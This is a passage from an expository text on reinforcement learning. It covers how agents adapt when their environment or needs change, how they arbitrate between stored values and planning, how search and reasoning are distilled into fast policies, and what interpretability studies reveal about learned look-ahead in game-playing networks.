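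*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and searching with it don't ensure that an agent can revise what is outdated and keep what is still valid. It also points out that LoCA tests only a narrow kind of change.

### Recent results on adaptation

Much of the newer work changes the physics of the environment instead of its rewards. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated body walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the body's motors. An agent that kept training on its full buffer of past records did not recover. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, its average return was 256, compared with 459 for an agent that kept only its 10,000 most recent records. With weakened motors, the averages were 173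 and 467. The agent could also detect the doubled gravity by itself within 200 to 1,000 frames, from a sudden rise in its model's prediction errors.

When gravity rose by only half, however, much of the old experience was still correct. The agent that kept everything returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that discarded its old records leveled off at about 716. Yang's results come from one walking task with three runs per condition, all starting from the same trained agent, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that what to discard depends on both the size of the change and how closely a record's age tracks how outdated it is.

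Slow updating may not be the main problem. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a neural-network version of the successor representation in environments that change smoothly and continually. It finds that performance declines mainly because learning becomes unstable, and less because the agent has lost the ability to learn new things. If so, making such an agent overwrite its stored knowledge faster could worsen its performance.

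Adaptation can take a long time on real machines. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in its handling and about 40,000 to go from simulation to the real world. Advance preparation can shorten this. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) trained a second network to adjust an agent's model using a small sample of new experience. The agent then adapted to changes in physics, body or reward with only seconds of data. But the new environment had to belong to a family the designers had prepared for, so an unexpected kind of change could still leave the agent with a stale model.

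### Needs that change every day

An animal's rewards change even when the outside world doesn't. Suppose the prize in the corridor is a loaf of bread, worth 10 to a hungry agent and 0 to a full one. If the agent is hungry on half of its trips and its step size is small, the door's value settles near 5, which is too low when the agent is hungry and too high when it is full. More experience doesn't help, because the stored value is already the correct average.

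If the agent counts hunger as part of its state and learns a separate value for each level, it has no learned value for a level it has never experienced. Animals, however, can cope with new needs at once. *Reward Bases* describes experiments in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The researchers then put the rats into a state that mimicked severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and they immediately approached the salt lever. A TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it had tasted the salt water in the new state and found it rewarding.

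*Reward Bases* proposes a repair that keeps the speed of stored values. The agent weights its separate values for food, water and so on by its present needs, then adds them up:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Here *Vᵢ(s)* is the stored value of the state for one type of reward, such as food, and *mᵢ* is how much the agent currently needs that reward. In the corridor, the entrance would have a stored food value of 8.1, which stays the same however hungry the agent is. A hungry agent multiplies it by 1 and sets out, a full one multiplies it by 0 and stays where it is, and a slightly hungry one might multiply it by 0.3 and get 2.43.

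Planning or a successor representation could also explain the rats' behavior. Fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behavior to their bodily needs, which is an argument for a simpler mechanism. The proposal predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to one type of reward than to another. In recordings from a monkey that received juice or banana, some neurons responded more to pictures predicting banana and others to pictures predicting juice. This support is weak so far because the data cover only 19 neurons in one animal.

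The repair works only for types of reward that the agent already tracks separately. The weighted sum is exact only for the policy the agent followed while learning, so if a new need calls for a different route, the stored values may be wrong for that route. If someone takes the bread away, a hungry agent still multiplies the stored food value of 8.1 by a weight of 1, and it has to find the room empty to learn that the value is out of date.

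## Choosing between stored values and fresh planning

An agent that has both a table of stored values and a model of the world can act on the stored values immediately or first use the model to work out a new answer. Researchers call this choice arbitration.

Suppose the building has two corridors, and the prize of 10 is nearly always in the left one, so the agent's stored values send it left. A notice at the entrance gives enough information to work out where the prize is today, but doing so takes time that costs the agent 2. If the prize has moved and the agent goes left anyway, it loses 10. Let *p* be the chance that the stored values lead to the wrong choice, *L* the loss when they do, and *c* the cost of planning. If planning always finds the right answer, the agent should rely on its stored values when

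$$p\,L < c$$

With *c* = 2 and *L* = 10, this holds while *p* is below 0.2, so the stored values are the better choice when they are right more than 80% of the time. If the prize were worth 50, they would have to be right more than 96% of the time. If the prize is worth 10 but planning fails one time in ten, the expected loss from planning is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, and the agent should use the stored values when they are right more than 70% of the time.

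*L* measures the harm done by a wrong choice, and this harm may be zero even when the stored value is far off. An agent that rates the left corridor at 10 when it is really worth 6 will still choose correctly if the best alternative is worth 4.

The comparison is easy once the agent has the three numbers, but it rarely knows *p*. Models of arbitration differ mainly in how the agent estimates the benefit of planning and whether they include the time and computation planning takes.

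### Using the less uncertain estimate

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) try to explain a pattern in experiments on rats. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. Researchers then make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. A rat that plans should press less, while one that relies on a stored value should press as before.

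Moderately trained rats press less, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. But even extensively trained rats remain sensitive to the change when they have two actions that produce two different foods. Some evidence, which the paper calls less persuasive, suggests that the final step of entering the magazine also stays sensitive after long training.

In the model of Daw and colleagues, a planning system and a caching system each estimate an action's value, with a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance. If planning gives a value of 8 with variance 2, and the cache gives 9 with variance 1, the agent uses 9. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, so an action that the agent knows pays off exactly half the time has no uncertainty, even though its result is unpredictable.

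The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. The planner can use each new experience to revise its estimates for every state, so it becomes reliable sooner. But when the tree of possibilities is large, the planner has to skip some branches, and the model represents the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of search. Looking up a cached value adds no such noise, but TD learning passes new information back slowly. Both systems also allow for changes in the world that make old experience less relevant, so neither becomes completely certain.

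Simulations of the model reproduced the pattern in rats. Early in training, the planner's value estimates were more certain for every action. Later, the cached estimate became more certain for pressing the lever, which takes an extra step of search to evaluate, but not for entering the magazine. With two actions and two foods, the agent had less experience of each action, and the planner's estimates remained more certain. In the corridor, a well-trained agent of this kind might use its stored value at the entrance and still plan at the open door.

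An agent can also combine the two methods within a single decision by searching a few steps ahead and using cached values for whatever lies beyond. At each stage, it can compare the two methods' uncertainties to decide whether to search further.

On this account, relying on a cache is reasonable, because both systems estimate the same future reward and after long training the cached estimate may be the more accurate one. But the model compares only accuracy and leaves out *c*. It also runs both systems for every decision, so an agent built this way would save no computation by choosing the cache.

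Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, point to evidence against the idea that the brain plans before every choice. Rats in a maze sometimes stop at a junction and turn their heads from side to side. As they do, cells in the hippocampus that normally track the rat's location fire as if it were moving down each branch. This activity disappears once the route has become a habit, which is hard to explain if the brain plans every time.

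### Comparing the benefit with the time lost

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, include the cost of planning directly. For each action *a*, their agent plans only if

$$\mathrm{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the reward the agent expects to gain from learning the action's exact value. On the right, τ is the planning time and R̄ is the agent's recent average reward per unit of time, so their product is the reward the agent gives up by planning.

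Knowing an action's exact value is useful only when it changes the agent's choice. This happens if the action that looked best turns out worse than the runner-up, or if another action turns out better than the apparent best. Because the agent keeps a probability distribution for each cached value, it can calculate how likely each case is and how much it would gain by switching.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the corridor is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth nothing, an average of 8. It could instead take a coin that is certainly worth 4. Planning would reveal what the corridor is worth, but this changes the agent's choice only if the corridor is empty, in which case the agent takes the coin and gains 4. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If planning takes two units of time and the agent usually earns 1 per unit, it gives up 2 by planning,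 so it should set off without planning. If it usually earns only 0.1 per unit, it gives up 0.2 and should plan.

Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever-pressing experiment with either 40 or 240 training trials before the food became harmful. After 40 trials, the agent was still planning because the value of perfect information exceeded the reward it would forgo by taking time to plan. When the food became harmful, its chance of pressing the lever dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative action. With 240 trials, the agent had stopped planning after about 100 and did not change its behavior immediately. Because the test delivered no food, the average reward gradually fell, so the agent would forgo less by planning. Its cached values for the two actions also moved closer together. The agent adjusted its behavior only when the value of perfect information exceeded the forgone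 reward again.

The model also explains why an agent keeps planning when two options are equally good. If two levers give different but equally attractive foods, the distributions of their cached values keep overlapping, so exact information could always change the choice. If one food is much better, the distributions separate and the agent stops planning. In the model of Daw and colleagues, by contrast, how an action compares with its alternatives does not affect which system the agent uses.

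Pezzulo and colleagues use a simpler estimate of the benefit. For a choice between two actions, the value of information about the first is

$$\mathrm{VoI}_1 = \frac{C_1}{|Q_1 - Q_2| + \epsilon}$$

*C*₁ is the uncertainty about the first action's cached value, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two cached values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The agent simulates the action's consequences if the result is above a fixed threshold (0.5 in the paper's simulations), which represents the effort and delay of planning.

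Suppose someone has removed the prize, and the agent's world model includes this change but its cached values do not. If the corridor has a cached value of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and the coin has a value of 4, the value of information is about 1 and the agent runs simulations. It runs three for each unit of uncertainty and treats the results as extra observations to average with the cached value. If all three simulations return 0, the corridor's value falls from 5 to 1.25 and the agent takes the coin. If the corridor's cached value had been 8 with the same uncertainty, the value of information would have been about 0.25, and the agent would have skipped the simulations and walked down the corridor to a room with no prize.

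Each of these models describes how an agent decides whether to start planning, but the agent must also decide when to stop. In resource-rational analysis, an approach associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, the best use of limited time and computation is the one with the highest "value of computation". *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes this value as the expected reward minus a penalty for the computation and time used.

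If looking one step ahead would raise the expected reward by 3, a second step by 1.5 and a third by 0.5, and each step uses up 1 unit of reward, the agent should look two steps ahead and then act. But stopping at the first step that gains less than it uses up can be a mistake. For example, working out that a corridor ends in a door may not help until the agent also works out what is behind the door.

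### Testing whether people plan more when planning pays

The usual test of planning in people is a two-step task that Nathaniel Daw and others introduced in 2011. In a version with a space theme, participants choose between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On the planet, participants choose an alien, which may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts between 25% and 75%.

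Suppose a spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the same spaceship again, because reward followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to choose the other spaceship, which usually goes to that planet. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found a problem with using this task to study arbitration. In their simulations, agents that relied more on planning did not earn more. The chances of treasure changed so slowly that stored values could keep up, and the result of a single trip gave little information about an alien's current chance of giving treasure. A good plan also often led to the wrong planet because of the rare trips.

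The researchers therefore designed a task in which planning earned more points. Each trial began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one spaceship always went to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and each planet gave a number of points that drifted between −4 and 5. After a high score on the red planet, a planner would choose the spaceship to that planet from either pair, but a model-free learner would have learned only about the spaceship it had just used.

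In the experiment, 406 people recruited online were each assigned 125 trials of either the original task or the new one. The analysis used data from 381 of them and estimated a planning weight for each person, where 0 means that first choices follow stored values alone and 1 means planning alone.

| | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 197 | 184 |
| Median planning weight | 0.27 | 0.48 |
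| Correlation of planning weight with reward | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial with no planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward per trial with full planning | 0.525 | 1.25 |

People planned significantly more in the task where planning earned more reward. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the possibility of losing points, for example, might have made people more careful even if they weren't weighing the benefits of planning against the effort.

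Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested this by varying the stakes. At the start of each trial, participants learned whether its rewards would count once or five times. In the new task, they planned more on high-stakes trials. In the original task, where planning brought no advantage, higher stakes made no difference. If people thought harder whenever more money was involved, the stakes should have mattered in both tasks.

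*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* replicated the first part of this result with 205 people and a similar task. The data were about 23 million times more likely if high stakes changed how much people planned than if they did not (a ratio called the Bayes factor). Participants also performed better on high-stakes trials, with an average score of 0.31 compared with 0.18 on low-stakes trials.

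The earlier models have difficulty explaining these results. Multiplying the rewards by five doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate, so comparing their uncertainties gives no reason to plan more. Kool and colleagues argue in their 2018 chapter that the models of Keramati and Pezzulo don't readily explain the effect either. Keramati's model could perhaps explain half of it. In the coin example, multiplying the rewards by five on one trial raises the value of perfect information from 0.8 to 4, which exceeds the cost of 2. But the model assumes that planning gives perfect information, so it seems to predict more planning in the original task too, where people did not respond to the stakes.

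The same chapter describes evidence that planning uses a limited resource. Participants showed almost no sign of planning on trials of the original task during which they had to hold two numbers in memory.

### Overtraining in people

If long practice makes cached values more certain, it should also make people less sensitive to changes in what their actions achieve, as it does in rats. This has been hard to show. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to induce habits experimentally and contrasts them with the many studies in which overtraining alone produced habits in healthy rats. Four laboratories then ran a preregistered experiment together and found no statistical evidence of an overall effect of the amount of training.

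Some apparent successes in demonstrating habits may also have other explanations. *Kicking the habit* (2018) examined a test used to identify habits in people. It found that participants who seemed to act out of habit knew about outcomes that could have guided their choices, so their behavior did not show that they were ignoring those outcomes.

Experiments that limit response time give clearer results. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then switched the correct keys for two of the pictures. When participants had to respond quickly, the highly trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When participants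 had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ.

Weighing the benefit of working out an answer against the time and effort it takes could explain both the failures and this success. Remembering which of four keys is now correct takes little effort, so with enough time *c* is small and people have little reason to rely on what they stored. A short deadline makes *c* much larger, because a late answer may be worth nothing. However, the old response might simply become ready sooner, without any such weighing. The experiment also concerns stored actions, which may not depend on stored values at all.

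Stored responses can influence behavior more in some situations than in others, even under a deadline. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a practiced sequence of actions sometimes matched the current goal and sometimes conflicted with it. The paper's modeling suggests that at least half of them adjusted how much the habit influenced their responses depending on whether it matched the goal.

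### The cost of deciding whether to plan

Choosing between stored values and planning also takes computation. To find out exactly how much a decision would improve with planning, an agent would have to do the planning, so it would save nothing. If it estimates the improvement, it must decide how much effort to put into the estimate, then how much to put into that decision, and so on. Kool and colleagues call this the problem of infinite regress.

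The models stop the regress by estimating the value of planning in a way that takes little computation. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* notes that the value of information is notoriously difficult to calculate, so existing models either assume that planning gives perfect information or use an approximation. The model of Keramati and colleagues uses a short formula to calculate the value of perfect information from the distributions of the cached values, without any planning.

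The agent therefore uses its cached values to judge whether those same values are reliable. In the simulation with 240 training trials, the agent's world model already included the fact that the food was now harmful, and one round of planning would have changed its behavior. But the cached values had been stable for a long time and were far apart, so the formula gave planning a low value and the agent did not use this information. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with spoken instructions. Telling people about a change can make their planning more accurate without affecting their cached values, so in the model it would not make them plan more.

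An agent can use other warning signs, such as recent prediction errors. Kool and colleagues describe a model by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty that gives more influence to whichever system has recently predicted better. But an error appears only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the first wrong step does serious harm.

Kool and colleagues propose that the brain learns when to plan the same way it learns the value of actions. For each task, it records how much reward planning and acting on stored values have each brought, and subtracts a fixed penalty from the figure for planning. They call the results "controller values". Suppose that, in a set of corridors, planning has brought an average reward of 8 per trip and the penalty is 2, while acting on stored values has brought an average of 7. The controller values are 6 for planning and 7 for acting on stored values, so the agent acts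 on its stored values without estimating on each trip how much planning would help.

Some evidence suggests that people learn when to plan. In one experiment with 140 participants, some people often saw the same starting pair of spaceships repeated, so repeating whatever had just worked was enough. Others saw the pairs alternate often, which made planning more useful. In a later test, those who had seen more alternation planned more. Learning can also produce habits that trigger planning, such as checking the traffic report before leaving work.

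A controller value is also a stored value, and it can hide a mistake because it is an average. Suppose the agent uses the same two controller values for 100 corridors that it visits equally often, and someone removes the prize from one of them. If each prize was worth 7, the average reward from acting on stored values falls only from 7 to 6.93, still well above 6. The agent therefore keeps using its stored values everywhere, including in the empty corridor, where they stay wrong until TD learning corrects them. Separate controller values for each corridor would reveal the problem sooner, but the agent would need more experience to learn them.

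A language model that can write out its reasoning before answering has a similar choice. Its developers could train it to choose by rewarding correct answers and penalizing length. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and a long chain of reasoning subtracts 0.2. On simple arithmetic, the model might be right 95% of the time if it answers at once and 99% of the time if it reasons first. Its average reward would then be 0.95 for answering at once and 0.79 for reasoning first. On difficult problems, it might be right 20% of the time without reasoning and 80% of the time with it, for average rewards of 0.2 and 0.6.

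Training on this signal would favor reasoning about questions that resemble the difficult ones. The model doesn't have the two success rates for a new question, so its choice depends on features that went with success in training. A familiar riddle with one crucial word changed may have all the features of an easy question. The model would then probably give the old solution at once, although a few lines of reasoning might have revealed the change.

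## Turning search and reasoning into fast policies

An agent that plans can use its plans as training examples. A neural network learns to give the answers that planning reached, and the agent can then get an answer from a single pass through the network. This is a form of amortization, because the agent does the heavy computation once, in training, and reuses the result in all its later decisions.

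### Direct and amortized optimization

A direct optimizer works out each problem afresh when it comes up. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes this as a search for the answer *y* with the lowest score on an objective *f*, given a situation *x*:

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

The agent minimizes this objective, so an agent that seeks reward would use the negative of the expected reward. For a robot, *x* might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and *y* the force to apply at each joint. A chess program that searches through possible continuations before every move is also a direct optimizer.

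An amortized optimizer fits a function to many problems that already have solutions:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(y^\star(x),\, \hat{y}_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *ŷ*(*x*) is the network's answer, and 𝓛 is a penalty that grows as this answer gets further from the known solution. The average is taken over the training problems. All the optimizing happens during training, and afterwards the network only computes *ŷ*(*x*). A network can also learn without solved examples if the training procedure scores its answers with *f* and adjusts θ to improve the average score.

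A trained network can save a great deal of time. In one of Amos's examples, it answers a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

Amos also separates methods by whether they can use the objective *f* at run time. A fully amortized model maps the situation directly to an answer without using *f*. A semi-amortized model does use *f*, usually to improve an initial guess over several steps.

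Suppose a network has learned how far to push a cart so that it stops at a mark, which was always 4 meters away in training. The objective is the squared distance from the mark, (*y* − 4)². The mark is then moved to 10 meters, but the network's input doesn't include its position. A fully amortized model still outputs 4. A semi-amortized model starts at 4 and takes steps that lower the new objective, (*y* − 10)². If each step covers half the remaining distance, it reaches 7, then 8.5, then 9.25. A fully amortized model could also have output the correct distance if the mark's position had been part of its input and had varied in training.

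### Search and network in a loop

For board games, a search program can supply the solved problems. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The method repeats four steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
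2. A search program works out a strong move in each position.
3. A new network learns to copy the search program's choices.
4. The search program uses the new network to decide which moves to examine first, which makes its play stronger.

The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position, returns more often to moves that have done well, and then plays the move it has tried most. It ran 10,000 simulations to choose each move. A network can be trained to predict either the move the search chose or how often the search tried each move. If the search tried three moves 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 times, a network trained on how often each was tried learns the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%.

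Both kinds of network failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. But the one that had learned the proportions was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 57% against the other. The proportions show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on avoiding serious mistakes.

After more training, this network won 87 of 162 games without looking ahead, playing against the search it had copied. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games. Each simulation took twice as long with the network, but a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

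The network guides the search through a bonus added to each move's score:

$$\text{bonus}(s,a) = 100\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here *π̂*(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network gives the move, and *n*(*s,a*) is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 60% starts with a bonus of 60, which falls to 0.6 after 99 tries and 0.06 after 999. The network's stored judgment therefore matters most at the start, and the search results gradually replace it.

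*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go, as using the same cycle, with tree search as the step that improves the policy. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how this training works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Its network has two outputs. The policy output learns to predict the share of tries that the search gave each move, and the value output learns to predict who will win the game. The search uses the value output to rate the positions it reaches, so even planning relies partly on stored estimates.

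### How much a single pass captures

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength such programs lose without search. They also trained networks to copy Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish rated every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, taking up to 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and would have taken about 8,864 days on one machine rating moves one at a time. The trained network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one.

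| Program | How it chooses moves | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network copying Stockfish | Move ratings only | 2299 | 95.4% |
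| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero's policy output was 693 Elo points weaker than the full program, which gives it an expected score of only about 2% against that program. Leela's gap was 566 points, for an expected score of about 4%. The network that copied Stockfish was 412 points weaker than Stockfish itself. These figures are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their training and inputs, so the comparisons within one program are the safest.

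Using a single pass, the largest network still reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a new one, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

One of the network's weaknesses came from its training data, which recorded a 100% chance of winning whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, however many moves the mate would take. The network therefore rated a mate in three and a mate in five equally, so its ratings showed that a position was won but not how to win it. It sometimes switched back and forth between winning plans, and could end up drawing or even losing a won game. To fix this, the researchers consulted Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%.

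### Shortening written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning also works through each problem from scratch. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each token requires another pass through the network. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer needs 2,001 passes instead of the one needed for an immediate answer. Developers can reduce this computation by distillation, which here means training a model to reach the same answers with less written reasoning or none.

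Replacing step-by-step reasoning with an immediate answer is hardest on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a model has learned who manages each employee in a company. To find the person three levels above Dana, it can write down Dana's manager, then that person's manager, then the next, using a fact it has already learned at each step. To answer at once, it needs a direct link from Dana to the person three levels up, which its training may not have included.

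*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) develops this argument mathematically. Its bound on how much worse a step-by-step model does on new data includes a term proportional to √(*T*/*n*), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of training examples for each kind of step. This term therefore doubles with four times as many steps and halves with four times as many examples. The argument assumes that training covers the individual steps, so it doesn't apply to a problem that needs an unfamiliar kind of step.

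Shortening a model's reasoning seems to do little harm to its accuracy, even on unfamiliar material. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) trained two models on math problems to reason more briefly, then tested them on other subjects and question formats. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller model's output shrank by over 70% and the larger model's by over 55%, while both kept their accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, output shrank by more than 53%, and accuracy rose by 3.54 and 4.54 percentage points.

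GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and nine more correct answers and could be due to chance. The larger model still wrote more on harder math problems, so it may have learned to leave out unnecessary text while keeping the steps that mattered. Halving the reasoning is a much milder change than removing it, so these figures provide little evidence about immediate answers to unfamiliar problems with many steps, where the theory gives the most reason to expect a loss.

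*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models to reach the right answer from reasoning that is cut off early. On benchmarks not used in this training, the trained models consistently did better than the originals when their reasoning was cut off, especially when very little reasoning was available. With plenty of reasoning, the two did about equally well. This suggests that models can learn a general skill of answering from partial reasoning.

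Another approach, used in *Program Distillation* (2026), has language models write programs that then make decisions without calling a model. Claude Opus 5 went through 645 rounds of candidate programs, the most of any model tested. Most of the computation again happens before use, but the result is a program that people can read, and if its objective is written explicitly, they may be able to edit it.

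### Changing the objective after training

An amortized policy can reproduce a planner's choices without necessarily containing the objective the planner used to make them. Suppose a planner solves thousands of floor plans, each with a key, a coin worth 4, and a prize worth 10 behind a locked door. The best route nearly always leads to the key and through the door, and a network learns to copy these routes. If the coin's value then rises to 20, a planner given the new value heads for the coin at once, but the network keeps heading for the key until someone retrains it.

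Like a table of state values, a copied policy may not show whether the key is a means or an end. Suppose a second planner gets 5 for picking up the key, 5 for going through the door and nothing for the prize, but chooses the same route as the first on every floor plan. Training a network on its routes in the same way would produce the same network.

Learning the proportions from a search doesn't solve this problem. A network might give the key a probability of 95% and the coin 5%, but these numbers don't show how much more the coin would have to be worth to be the better choice.

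The network can respond to a new objective if its input includes the objective and its training covered a wide enough range of objectives. A language model, for instance, may give different answers to requests for the cheapest route and the fastest one. If the network can't respond to the new objective, developers have to run the planner with the new rewards and train the network on the new solutions. If they use expert iteration, the old network initially biases the search toward the moves it learned under the old rewards, but this bias fades as the search tries each move more often.

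### Planning inside the network

Amortized policies may still plan, because training rewards good answers and, for some problems, searching inside the network may be the best way to produce them. Good moves alone aren't enough to tell whether a network is searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a network from the Leela team found grandmaster Nigel Short's famous long king walk, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce such a move.

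*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no explicit world model or separate search program. It learned from 250 million steps of play, and its network processes the board three times before each move.

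The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity at each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

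Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by building levels with a short path and a long path, then editing the network's activity to represent the long one. After edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long path in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% after random edits of similar size. Edits to the route of a box succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

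The agent's plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving. Early in training, the agent's ability to solve extra levels by waiting developed together with its internal representations of routes. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it rests mainly on individual examples. The researchers leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

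This kind of planning can adapt to changes in the board's layout but probably not to changes in the reward. The agent replanned in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, although it had not trained on such levels. But nothing on the board represents the reward for putting boxes on targets, so if the designers began rewarding the agent for keeping boxes off targets, it would presumably keep planning routes to them until further training changed its network. The successor representation, by contrast, adapts better to new rewards than to new routes.

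Leela's chess policy network makes only one pass per position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied it on puzzles where the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. A simple classifier could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy from the network's activity on the starting position.

The researchers then replaced the activity at single squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it at the square where the player's second move would land could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, on average. Changing most other squares had much less effect. They also found one connection that often carried information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the single number for this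 connection to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their results don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

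Leela's policy network may play a different move even when it looks ahead successfully. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of these puzzles, its value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

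The later layers increasingly favored safe play. Adjusting the network's activity to counter this preference led it to find the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In these positions, a learned preference that normally helps the network win had overridden a winning line it had already found.

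## How stored value spreads to new situations

Leela's network can rate a chess position that nobody has played before, because it calculates its ratings from the arrangement of the pieces. An agent that stores values in a table can't do this, because it only learns a state's value by visiting that state. Tables also become impossibly large. Even without keys or chests, a small maze of 13 by 13 squares, each either wall or floor, has 2¹⁶⁹ possible layouts, which is more than 10⁵⁰.

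Large agents therefore use function approximation, which means they calculate the value of any state from the same limited set of adjustable numbers. When an agent learns about one state, it changes these numbers, which can also change the values of other states, including states it has never visited.

### A value made of two features

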